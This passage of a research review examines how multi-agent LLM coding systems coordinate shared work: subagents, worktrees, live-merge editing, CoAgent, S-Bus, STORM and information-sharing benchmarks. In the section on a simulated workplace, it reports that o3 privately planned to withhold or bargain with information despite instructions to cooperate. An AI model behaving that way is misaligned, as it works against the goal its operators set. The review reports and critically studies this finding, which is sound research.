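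Two of the ten DevEval projects account for three quarters of the gain on that benchmark. The CodeProjectEval result is more robust, because Co-Coder passed more tests than the single agent in 16 of the 18 projects, and neither passed any in the other two. The trial can't separate the effects of grouping and ordering, since the one-agent-per-file version had neither. GPT-5 mini is also a small model, and a stronger one may need less help keeping a dozen files consistent. When nearly every file depends on every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group, and the work is sequential again.

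### Do parallel subagents pay?

Codex and Claude Code let an agent decide when to start helpers, called subagents. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, November 2026) compared Codex with and without subagents on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent writes a Python library from a description. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program and can run the original to compare the output. Both benchmarks score the result with hidden tests. The two conditions differed only in whether the main agent was allowed to delegate. When allowed, it delegated in every run with GPT-5.6 Sol.

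| Benchmark and model | Tests passed alone | Tests passed with subagents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

These gains are small compared with the variation between runs, since two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. More than half of the GPT-6.1 Sol gain comes from a single task. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

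Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks, where they raised the average score by 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu, Yin and Zhang suspected that single agents were stopping too early, once their own narrow checks passed. They added one sentence telling a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent to explore the original program thoroughly first and check every recorded behaviour before finishing. This raised its average score by 6.7 points and its cost by half, whereas subagents nearly quadrupled the cost. On the median task, however, the added sentence gained only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents. It also did not help the two newer models, of which GPT-6.1 Sol already worked longer before stopping.

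Like CAID, the study found that a team scores somewhat higher than a single agent and costs several times as much. It does not confirm the benefit of worktrees, because Codex's subagents share a workspace. It also leaves out Commit0, because that benchmark lets agents run the tests that decide their score. Those tests gave CAID's engineers an unusually good way to check each piece before merging it, and few real projects could have tests that good for code that doesn't exist yet. If single agents lose points mainly by stopping early, part of CAID's gain may come from extra checking rather than from how it organizes the work.

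A month earlier, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, had tested Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks, with and without subagents. Claude Code solved six of the 28 longest tasks with subagents, compared with two without them, but it solved only 59 of 100 ordinary repair tasks with subagents, compared with 83 without. With subagents, each product used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens and took longer on average.

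They also read all 1,062 runs in which subagents were available and labelled 804 coordination failures. In 213 of these (26.5%), agents wrote over or into each other's work, and separate worktrees could have prevented many of them. Worktrees can't fix another 282, in which agents ran out of budget after spreading the work over many agents or ended subagents too early. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool with many commands. It assigned 22 of the commands to 20 subagents and waited for all 20 to report. When time ran out, 18 were still working and one of the main commands did not exist. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

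### Merging every edit as it happens

Worktrees keep agents' edits separate until a task is done, whereas conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) send every small edit to everyone immediately. In a shared text, each character has a permanent identifier. An insertion refers to its neighbours by their identifiers rather than by line number, so it keeps its place when others change the text around it. If two people insert something at the same spot, a fixed rule decides whose text comes first. Every copy follows the same rule, so the order in which edits arrive doesn't affect the final text.

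Suppose a file contains the line `timeout = 30`. Agent A changes the 30 to 45 while agent B changes it to 60. The merge deletes the 30 and keeps both agents' insertions, so every copy now reads `timeout = 4560`. The copies match and the program runs, but it waits 76 minutes instead of 45 or 60 seconds. Git would have reported a conflict instead of combining the two edits.

*CodeCRDT* reduces such collisions by having agents claim their work. One agent writes an outline of a web page with gaps marked as TODO, and up to five others fill them in. To claim a gap, an agent writes its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds and checks that its name is still there. The paper proves that two agents can't both claim the same gap, but the proof assumes that everyone's edits have arrived by the time an agent checks. The paper reports that the median edit takes 50 milliseconds to spread and the slowest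 5% take more than 200, so two agents could sometimes each see their own name and take the same gap.

The trial covered six small web applications, with 50 parallel and 50 sequential runs of each, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how the parallel runs differed from the sequential ones.

| Application | Time | Length of code | Time per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | −21.1% | −11% | −11.4% |
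| Registration form | −7.1% | +10% | −15.3% |
| Markdown editor | −7.2% | −12% | +5.8% |
| Pomodoro timer | +35.9% | +82% | −25.3% |
| Dashboard | +29.1% | +98% | −34.8% |
| Algorithm visualizer | +39.4% | +189% | −51.8% |

Parallel work was 13.1% slower overall. *CodeCRDT* attributes the slowdowns to the extra code, since the agents were faster per character in five of the six applications. But several agents writing at once should produce characters faster than one, and 82% more code does not by itself help a user who wants a timer. Some of the extra code may be useful, and some may come from agents separately solving the same small problem. The trial can't show how much was useful because it never tested whether the applications worked. A language model graded them, giving the parallel versions higher marks for performance and lower marks for code quality.

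Every run ended with matching copies, but semantic conflicts remained, such as two declarations of the same variable or data of the wrong type. From an inspection of 60 runs, the paper estimates their rate at 5 to 10%. It also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5 to 10%, so the true rate is unknown. The trial also doesn't show whether live merging beats worktrees, because the sequential runs used the same shared document.

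### What a clean merge can hide

A worktree protects an agent from other agents' changes by hiding them, so a mismatch is not found until the merge or later. In the renaming case, agent A's tests would have passed because its worktree still contained `f_A`, and only a test of the merged program would have failed.

CAID is not fully protected against this, because its engineers run their tests before the merge and, on Commit0, the manager is instructed not to run tests itself. A clash between two finished branches can go unnoticed in the main branch until an engineer next runs a test that touches it. Ordering tasks by dependency makes such clashes rarer, but it doesn't help if someone later changes code that others have already built on. Testing after every merge would catch more clashes, although in a project with many branches it may be necessary to choose which merges to test first.

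Tests catch only faults in the cases they cover. In one long run described by Lyu, Yin and Zhang, a main agent with subagents added a check while rebuilding a compiler. The check rejected any string followed by a line break, which every import line contains. The agent then ran 27 tests, but they all used one-line programs and missed the fault. The researchers traced 15 breaks of this type in long runs with subagents, and the agent's own tests had missed 14 of them. Single agents also caused 15 such breaks, so the weakness is not limited to teams.

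Merging also cannot supply code that no agent wrote. In another run, the main agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the language Lua and assigned each of the nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the interpreter's record of which functions were running, but no agent had written the code to provide it. This omission accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent's version passed.

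Some resources that agents share can't be copied. A worktree duplicates the project's files but not the database, network ports or running servers that the agents may also share. Li and colleagues attributed 54 of the 804 failures they examined to a contaminated shared environment. In the canary case, both agents had to change the same live cluster, so separate copies of its configuration files would not have kept their changes apart. A team can try its changes on a test system first, but it must still apply them to the live one, which may have changed in the meantime.

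## Trials of concurrency control at run time

Several systems from 2026 have agents work on shared state rather than separate copies, and put a layer of software between the agents and their tools. This layer records what each agent reads and writes, and responds when one agent changes something another has relied on. CoAgent notifies the affected agent, S-Bus and STORM reject its next change, and Token Coherence marks its copy of the document as out of date.

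### CoAgent: notify the agent and let it repair

A conventional program can't judge whether a concurrent change affects it, so a database has to make the program wait or start over. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent on the idea that a language model can read a notice of the change, decide whether it matters, and redo only the steps that depended on the old value.

Every tool call passes through CoAgent, and each tool declares which objects it reads and writes, such as a file or a Kubernetes service. CoAgent can therefore identify which agents may have outdated information after a write.

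#### Why notices need an order

The simplest design would notify every agent whenever something it has read changes. Two small tasks show how these notifications can continue forever. Agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. Suppose both values start at 8 and the agents work at the same speed.

| Step | Notices in both directions | Notices only from A to B |
|---|---|---|
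| Start | x = 8, y = 8 | x = 8, y = 8 |
| Both agents write | x = 4, y = 4 | x = 4, y = 4 |
| Repairs after the first notices | x = 2, y = 2 | x = 4, y = 2 |
| Repairs after the second notices | x = 1, y = 1 | No further notices |

When both agents send each other notices, each repair makes the other agent's value outdated again. If A had gone first and B second, the result would have been x = 4 and y = 2. Sending notices only from A to B gives the same result. B learns that x is now 4 and changes y to 2, while A keeps its value because A comes first in the order, when y was still 8.

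#### How the protocol works

CoAgent applies this idea to any number of agents with four rules:

1. It ranks the agents before they start. The final state has to match what they would have produced one after another in that order.
2. It filters reads. An agent sees the changes of agents ranked before it, but not those of agents ranked after it, even if their changes have already taken effect.
3. It sends notices up the ranking. When an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, the later one receives the new value before its next step. It can then keep, revise or withdraw its own work.
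4. It reorders misplaced writes. Changes take effect immediately, so a later-ranked agent may change an object first. When an earlier-ranked agent then changes the same object, CoAgent undoes the later agent's change, applies the earlier one and reapplies the later one on top.

In the renaming case, if B ranks first, A receives a notice that `utils.py` has changed and can correct its import. If A ranks first, it can keep using `f_A`, and B then has to fix the call. B receives a notice about `main.py` only if it has searched the project for uses of the function.

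Rules 2 and 4 require CoAgent to be able to recover an earlier state. It can keep old copies of files, but to run a query on a live database, it may have to undo later-ranked changes first and then notify the agents whose changes it undid. Every tool that changes something therefore saves the information needed to reverse the change before making it. For instance, a tool that deletes a database first exports its contents.

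CoAgent holds actions that can't be undone, such as emails and payments, until every earlier-ranked agent has finished. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also delays such actions, until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, the system sent all the valid emails and none of the invalid ones. This protection works only if someone has correctly labelled the action as irreversible.

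#### What the proof assumes

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that a finished run is serializable in the chosen order. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Each agent would complete its task if it worked alone from a suitable starting state.
2. Agents touch shared state only through registered tools, the tools touch only what they declare, and agents take in every notice before their next action.
3. An agent that receives a notice correctly judges whether the change affects its plan, and redoes exactly the steps that depended on the old value.

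The third assumption depends on the model's judgement, so CoAgent's guarantee is weaker than a database's. The second can also depend on a model, because where no suitable tools exist, another language model, the ToolSmith, writes them and declares which objects they touch. If it omits an object, no agent will receive notices about it.

### CoAgent's trials

The trials used five office tasks from WorkBench, a simulated workplace with email, calendars and customer records, and five Kubernetes tasks from AIOpsLab. For each task, Lyu and colleagues wrote a second task that conflicted with it. Two agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted each pair ten times under each of five arrangements, for 100 trials per arrangement. A trial passed if the final state matched the result of doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order. An agent that had to start over five times in a row failed.

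| Arrangement | Speed compared with serial work | Tokens compared with serial work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1 | 1 | Standard for comparison |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | 13% of trials passed |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | above 1 | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | Correctness about 5% below serial work |

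Locking and optimistic control prevented most of the errors but lost nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. The time was lost because the agents read broadly, which caused deadlocks under locking and failed checks under optimistic control.

In the canary case, the two tasks took 50.2 seconds when run one after the other. Locking took 53.1 seconds because a deadlock forced agent B to start again, and optimistic control took 63.7 seconds because B discarded about 32 seconds of work. CoAgent took 32.8 seconds. When agent A repaired `geo`, B received a notice, read the image again and changed only the canary's image. B finished this repair 6.4 seconds after A's change.

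These comparisons apply to pairs of short tasks designed to conflict, and optimistic control would do better where conflicts are rare. No trial had more than two agents, so the results don't show how CoAgent performs when one change triggers notices to many other agents.

#### Misjudged notices

In five of the 100 CoAgent trials, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better than DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, but did not test any on these tasks.

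The error rate matters more in longer runs. If agents misjudged 5% of notices and the mistakes were independent, a run with 20 notices would have only a 36% chance of having no such mistakes. CoAgent's notices include the new value, which gives them an advantage over the bare alerts that GLM 5.2 agents sometimes failed to follow up.

A separate trial tested the ToolSmith on 71 AIOpsLab tasks with a stronger DeepSeek model. An agent with ordinary command-line access solved 45. An agent restricted to the ToolSmith's tools solved 63 and took 20% less time, apparently because the list of tools suggested what to check. The trial shows that declared tools need not make an agent less capable. No other agent was changing the cluster, though, so the trial couldn't test whether the declarations were complete enough to prevent conflicts.

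### Rejecting work based on outdated reads

The S-Bus server tracks what agents read, so it doesn't rely on tools to declare it. The server stores the shared state as named pieces of text, called shards, each with a version number. When an agent fetches a shard through an ordinary web request, the server logs which version the agent received. When the agent submits a change, the server compares the logged versions with the current ones. It rejects the change if the target shard, or any other shard the agent has fetched, now has a newer version. The agent then has to read again and redo the change.

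*S-Bus* illustrates this with four agents fixing a bug in Django. Two of them read that the project uses the database PostgreSQL, and a third then switches it to SQLite. Without the check, the first two would write a migration script and tests for the wrong database. With it, the server rejects both submissions. (When four agents actually worked on this bug, no such conflict occurred.)

In a larger test, four agents designed data pipelines for organizations such as hospitals and online shops. Each wrote one part and read the others. With the check off, 590 of 639 accepted changes relied on an outdated version of another part. With the check on, none of 638 did, but the check rejected about half of all submissions. The drop to zero confirms that the software works as intended, since the check rejects exactly what the test counts. The test did not measure whether the designs were better.

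#### How much the log covers

The earlier figure of 26.1% for detected reads covers only shards that an agent fetched and used in the same step. When fetches from earlier steps are included, the log contains 99.8% of the shards that agents said they had used.

*S-Bus* lowers its coverage estimate to below 70% because agents overstate what they use, by 32% according to a language model and 49% according to a human annotator. But overstatement can't reduce coverage that much, because if nearly every shard an agent lists is in the log, so is nearly every listed shard it really used. The larger uncertainty is how much agents rely on without reporting it.

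Even a complete log can be misleading. In one experiment, a program detected when an agent mentioned a shard and fetched the latest version for the agent. The log was then up to date, but the agent had already written its text from the old version. The final state was corrupted in all 20 trials, as it was without any protection.

#### The same check for coding agents

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, apply a similar check to code. In their system, STORM, a manager divides the work among engineer agents that share one workspace. An engineer can't save a file if a file it has read has since changed. The rejection includes the current text, the differences and a list of other outdated files. The engineer also gets a short reservation on the file, so two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. Each rejection discards only one edit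 rather than a whole task.

The researchers compared STORM with a single agent and with a worktree system like CAID on Commit0-Lite. Each team had four engineers, and the scores are the average share of tests passed per library.

| Model | One agent | Worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

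STORM beat worktrees with all three models, but it beat a single agent only with Claude. When every test counted equally, which gave large libraries more weight, STORM came first with all three models. It also came first with all three on PaperBench, although with Claude it led worktrees by only 1.4 points.

The worktree teams did worse than a single agent with all three models tested here, whereas Geng and Neubig found that they did better with all three of theirs. The two studies used different models, and researchers may tune their own system more carefully than a rival's, so STORM's lead over worktrees is uncertain. A better comparison is with Claude engineers who shared a workspace and were only instructed to keep apart. They scored 65.4%, about 17 points below STORM. Some of that gap may come from the comments that STORM's engineers leave in the code to explain their intentions.

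Judging by the published ratios, STORM with Claude cost about 4.4 times as much as a single agent and took twice as long.

### When up-to-date agents did worse

One experiment in *S-Bus* found that agents did worse with current information, contrary to the assumption behind rejecting outdated work. Four agents running GPT-4o-mini worked on 20 coding tasks and all wrote to the same shard. In half of the 1,000 runs, one agent stopped fetching the shard after the fifth step and worked from a copy saved at the start. It still submitted its changes with the current version number, so the server accepted them. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the final text was corrupted.

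It found corruption in 203 of the 500 runs with up-to-date agents (40.6%) and in 145 of the 499 valid runs with a stale agent (29.1%). The paper attributes the difference to redundancy. Agents that all read the same latest text tended to propose the same next step, while the stale agent went back to earlier parts of the problem and so worked on something different.

This is plausible, but the paper gives no count of redundant proposals. The outcome measure is also weak, because the judge was the same model as the agents and nobody had checked its verdicts against human ones. The statistical test treats all the runs as independent, although they share only 20 tasks. Runs with a stale agent did better on ten tasks, worse on six and equally well on four. If staleness made no difference, a split at least this uneven across the 16 tasks that differed would occur about 45% of the time, so a few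 tasks may account for the overall difference.

Two related experiments compared runs with and without rejections. When four agents edited one shared plan, such as an investment portfolio, the judge found contradictions in all 90 runs with rejections and in 77 of 90 without them. Rejected agents tried again, so more of their incompatible proposals ended up in the plan. When each agent had its own shard, the judge rated all 600 runs coherent, with or without rejections, so that experiment could not have shown a benefit from them.

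None of these experiments showed that rejecting outdated work improved the result. They suggest that the check is unsuitable when several agents have to agree on one text, because agents who have all read the latest version can still disagree about what the text should say.

### How much retrying costs

Khan measured much less overhead from optimistic control than Lyu and colleagues did. In sessions with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it added about 8% to token use on one workload and no clear increase on the others. Locking added more overhead, although the 2.3-fold figure mentioned earlier applied only to Claude, and the figure for GPT-4o was at most 1.6. A failed check in Khan's sessions discarded one generated answer, whereas in Lyu and colleagues' trials it discarded everything the agent had done.

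The number of agents competing for the same item also matters. When 16 agents wrote to one S-Bus shard, the server rejected 85.6% of their attempts. At that rate, a change needs about seven attempts on average. If attempts were independent, an agent limited to five attempts per change would succeed 54% of the time.

Checking less often saves tokens but can let stale reads through. One of Khan's optimistic versions skipped the check for operations that wrote nothing, and stale reads remained in 3% of sessions on one workload. Even if an agent only reports what it has read, a stale read can mislead whoever uses the report.

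### Changes that don't matter

Many rejections are unnecessary, because a new version number shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on 16 operations. In one, an agent is about to release a data snapshot that has passed validation. An update to an audit record and a failed new validation both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation requires the agent to stop the release.

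They compared a version check with a check of the actual safety conditions, made at the moment of writing. In the main database test, both stopped every unsafe write. The version check also blocked 80% of the harmless changes, and the condition check blocked none. (The 80% reflects the mix of changes in the test, not how common harmless changes are in practice.)

The condition check depends on its list of conditions. When the researchers added five hazards that the list did not cover, it missed all five, while the version check caught three. In one that both missed, an agent deletes an unused file just as a new job starts to depend on it. The job's record is in a different table, so the file's record and version number stay the same.

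Version checks also depend on whether the software records the expected version number or the model supplies it. When the model supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. The model sometimes wrote a number it had never seen, which happened to match the new version.

An agent's next step after a rejected action depends on the message it gets. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different messages after blocking an unsafe action. The models tried the action again in 48.2% of cases when told only that the version had changed and shown a possibly outdated copy. This fell to 26.6% when they were shown the true current state, and to 1.6% when the message also named the failed condition. Larger models may need less explanation, but a clear message adds little overhead.

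### Token Coherence: avoiding unnecessary copies

The systems above try to prevent errors, whereas *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) mainly addresses token costs. Some multi-agent frameworks resend shared documents in full to every agent at every step. Five agents sharing an 8,192-token plan over 50 steps would receive 2,048,000 tokens, most of them unchanged text.

Computer processors have a similar problem, because each core keeps its own copies of data that other cores may change. The MESI protocol handles this by giving every copy one of four states, which Parakhin applies to agents and documents:

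- **Modified:** the agent has changed the document and holds the only valid copy.
- **Exclusive:** the agent holds the only valid copy but has not changed it.
- **Shared:** several agents may hold valid copies.
- **Invalid:** the copy is outdated, and the agent has to fetch the document again before using it.

In the recommended version, a finished change invalidates the other agents' copies, and each agent fetches the new text only when it next needs it. For n agents taking S steps, with W changes to each document, this saves at least 1 − (n + W)/S compared with resending everything. Four agents taking 40 steps with two changes per document would save at least 85%.

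Simulated savings were higher, at 95.0% when 5% of actions were writes, 92.3% at 10%, 88.3% at 25% and 84.2% at 50%. The simulation used no language model. Its agents acted at random in three quarters of their steps and chose among three documents with equal probability. Parakhin calls the lack of real runs the study's most significant limitation.

The savings are also measured against a baseline that wastes tokens on resending. Coding agents usually open files when they need them, so they already avoid much of that waste. In a simulation of agents that hold only references to documents and fetch them on demand, the recommended version used 20 times as many tokens as a version that updated every agent's copy immediately.

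Hardware timing doesn't transfer easily to agents either. An agent's exclusive right to change a document expires after 30 seconds by default. Parakhin saw the system cancel valid changes on slow cloud machines because the model was still writing when the time ran out.

Parakhin also reports that a model checker verified a limit on how long agents can work from outdated copies. But the specification printed in the paper doesn't enforce this limit. With the maximum set to three, an agent can break it by reading the document five times in a row.

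A deeper limitation of the comparison with processors is that an agent, unlike a core, can still use a copy marked invalid, because the old text stays in the agent's context even after it fetches the new version.

### Assumptions that no read reveals

Each system can act only on the information it records:

| System | What it records | What it does after a change |
|---|---|---|
| CoAgent | Objects that tools declare they read or write | Notifies later-ranked agents that have read the object |
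| S-Bus | Shards that agents fetch from its server | Rejects the agent's next submission |
| STORM | Files that agents read through its editor | Rejects the agent's next edit |
| Token Coherence | Which agents hold a valid copy of each document | Marks the other copies as invalid |

Suppose agent A tells agent C in a message that `utils.py` contains a function called `f_A`. Agent B then renames the function, and C writes code that calls it by the old name. Because C never opened `utils.py`, no record connects its work to that file, so CoAgent would not notify C, and S-Bus and STORM would accept C's code. Recording the message as a read wouldn't help, because the message has not changed. The same problem arises when an agent relies on what it learned in training about an older version of a library.

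The condition checks that Zheng and colleagues tested are a partial exception, because they examine the current state instead of the agent's past reads. A rule that every imported function must exist would catch C's mistake wherever the false belief came from. However, someone has to write that rule in advance, and it would not detect a function that kept its name but changed its behavior.

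## Trials of better messages, roles and training

A complete record of what each agent has read doesn't ensure that agents share what they know or act on what they learn. Some researchers have therefore tried to change how agents communicate, divide responsibility or learn, instead of changing the workspace. They mostly tested these remedies on puzzles, games and simulated workplaces. In most of these tasks, the facts don't change after an agent learns them, so a better score usually means that agents shared or used information better, not that they held fewer stale beliefs.

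### Three ways of passing on data

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu and colleagues divided the input of each of 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents. In one problem, each agent receives part of a list and must submit the largest number in the whole list. In the easiest problems, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting the whole list, any agent may need data from any other.

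The agents could send private messages, broadcast to everyone or write to shared files. The table shows the average share of agents that submitted the correct answer.

| Model | Private messages | Broadcasts | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 40.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

No channel was best for all three models. When two agents wrote to the same shared file, the later write replaced the earlier one, so agents could lose each other's updates even though their own input never changed. None of the benchmark's failure categories covers this kind of loss.

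The choice of channel mattered less than having to share the work. Two GPT-OSS-120B agents scored 82% on the easiest problems and 41% on the hardest, while one agent with all the data scored 97% and 80%.

The true shares of failures can also be calculated from the original counts, but not from the 67.1% that Yang and colleagues quote. Of 301 runs analysed, 148 failed. An agent submitted its answer too early in 112 runs, and the agents submitted different answers in 90. If all of these runs failed, early submission affected 76% of failures, disagreement affected 61%, and 91% had at least one of the two.

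In *Silo-Bench*, an agent receives no further messages after it submits, so its partners can't correct it. Making agents wait for their partners before submitting wouldn't have helped in the 86 runs where an agent had all the data and still computed the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather information well but combine it badly. They cite the easiest problems, where 88% of DeepSeek's answers were close to correct but only 62% were exact. Close answers are weak evidence for this conclusion, because an agent that averages the numbers from only 90 of 100 partners will also come close. The 86 runs with complete data are better evidence.

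### Who speaks first

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents different maps of the same small maze. Each map hid about half the cells, but together the maps showed everything. The agents had to agree on every move, and their score was the fraction of the route they completed. For example, if the shortest route had eight steps and they stopped two steps from the goal, they scored 0.75. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps.

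Some pairs failed because they used the same words for different things. One Grok 3 agent gave a cell's row first, while its partner gave the column first. The start and the goal had the same coordinates in either order, so neither agent noticed.

OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 typically opened by defining a coordinate system, describing its map and asking for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vaguer message, o3 partly copied that style and planned only the next few moves.

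The researchers then had o3 start a conversation before another copy of the weaker model took over. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models. Bringing o3 in later to rescue a conversation worked less well, particularly if the weaker agents had already exchanged many messages. o3 had seen only half the maze when it wrote its first message, so it couldn't have told the others the route. Its main contribution was probably a shared way of describing the maze.

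This remedy prevents false beliefs, but those beliefs come from misunderstanding rather than from a missed change, since the walls never move and both agents can read the whole conversation. Two coding agents with a perfectly clear way of naming functions would still be out of sync if one renamed `f_A` without telling the other.

### How much to say

A message can also leave out how sure the sender is. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with a small numerical example. Alice knows two facts, Bob knows one, and they have to answer a yes-or-no question. The chance that the answer is yes starts at 50%.

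1. Alice's first fact raises the chance to 70%.
2. Bob's fact lowers it to 55%.
3. Alice's second fact, whose meaning depends on Bob's, lowers it to 45%, so the better answer is no.

If they exchange percentages, Alice can work out Bob's fact from the 55% and reach the right answer. If they exchange only their preferred answers, Alice says yes, and so does Bob, because 55% is still more than half. Alice learns nothing about Bob's fact, so she says yes again. With these numbers, exchanging answers leads to the worse choice in a quarter of all cases.

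Shi and colleagues tested the idea on 30 mazes of the same kind, with four OpenAI models. Asking the agents to state probabilities for the next move was no better than having them name a move, except with GPT-4.1 mini, which improved slightly. The stated probabilities were unreliable, so the researchers trained a small program to correct them, so that a move given a 70% chance would be right about 70% of the time. After four rounds, the corrected probabilities had at least doubled the average success rate of every model.

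Part of this gain arises because the route always runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that replaced any report favouring up or left with equal chances of down and right. This rule worked about as well as the trained correction with GPT-5.4 nano but slightly worse with GPT-5, which suggests that agents can sometimes use the finer information the trained correction provides.

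Sending more text did not help. When two of the models passed on their full replies instead of probabilities, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4 nano could solve more than 85% of them with the complete map.

Corrected probabilities would do little for an agent that has missed an update. The correction program learns how often an agent is wrong in general, so it cannot detect that a particular file changed five minutes ago. Agent A would have reported with near certainty that `utils.py` contained `f_A`, which would have been correct on most days.

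### Unwilling or unable to help

Better messages help only if agents send them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents would share information in a simulated workplace where they lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. An agent could ask for any piece, and the holder could send a copy and keep its own. Every agent was instructed to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking for the pieces it needed, sending those requested and submitting tasks without delay.

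A low score could mean that agents didn't want to share or that they handled their own tasks badly. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent every necessary request and the agents mainly had to answer, so a low score suggests they were unwilling to share. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so a low score suggests the agents were unable to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, which was all they had to do.

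The researchers also tried two remedies. The first was a three-line protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit each task as soon as it was ready. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece, compared with $10,000 for a completed task. The table gives all results as a share of the program's 204 tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the published gains.

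| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Answers automated | With protocol | With payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
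| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

The clearest case is o3, which did nearly perfectly when software answered the requests and very badly when it had to answer them itself. Yadav and colleagues also read the private notes that agents wrote before acting. They found explicit plans to withhold information or bargain with it in 39.3% of o3's notes, and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

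Some of this apparent unwillingness may come from misunderstanding the rules. In one note, o3 advised waiting for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", even though senders kept a copy of whatever they sent.

The test is less convincing for o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, which the paper also classes as unwilling to share. Both did far worse when software made the requests than when they did everything themselves. Automating half of an agent's work should not lower its score, so the automated requests must have changed something else, perhaps by flooding the agents with requests. In normal runs, o3-mini truthfully answered 94.6% of the requests it received, which does not look like unwillingness to share.

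Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence and payments help models that lack willingness. That fits o3, which gained more from payment, but not GPT-5 mini or o3-mini, which gained more from the protocol. The protocol's effect on those two is unsurprising, since one line of it tells agents to send what others ask for. The payments were also larger than "10% of a task" suggests, because senders could earn a total of $4,000 by supplying all four pieces for one task.

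The protocol helped more than rewriting the agents' instructions did in CooperBench, where the gains were only marginal. Every task in this workplace has the same form, so three lines are enough to explain fully how to work together well. Nobody has equally short instructions for agreeing on how two features of a program should behave.

Neither remedy was tested on stale beliefs, because the pieces kept their values and the directory updated itself. Both got agents to pass on information, which would matter to an out-of-sync agent whose partner knows about a change and hasn't shared it.

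### Identical agents that make the same choice

Agents can also get in each other's way without holding any false belief about the work, as the 18 game-building agents did when they all created a branch called `mvp-game-loop`. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) call a broader version of this problem the symmetry trap, and they built a test for it called DivvyBench. Two copies of a model see the same eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, and have ten steps to take them all. They choose at the same moment and can't communicate. On competitive tasks, they have to choose different targets, or neither gets anything. On cooperative tasks, they have to choose the same one. Mixed tasks contain both kinds of target.

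Copies of one model tend to pick the same target, which helps on cooperative tasks and hurts on competitive ones. A common remedy is to have each agent predict what its partner will do, but when the partner is a copy, the prediction only repeats the agent's own reasoning. If both agents favour the red ball, each predicts that the other will take it and switches to the blue ball, so they collide again. In DivvyBench, agents predicted their partner's choice with more than 90% accuracy on cooperative tasks but only about 30% on competitive ones.

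Breaking the tie reliably requires a difference between the agents that both can identify. Yuan and colleagues named one agent the Leader and the other the Follower, but the names alone didn't help because they don't specify who takes which ball. With the model's randomness turned off, the named agents completed no competitive task.

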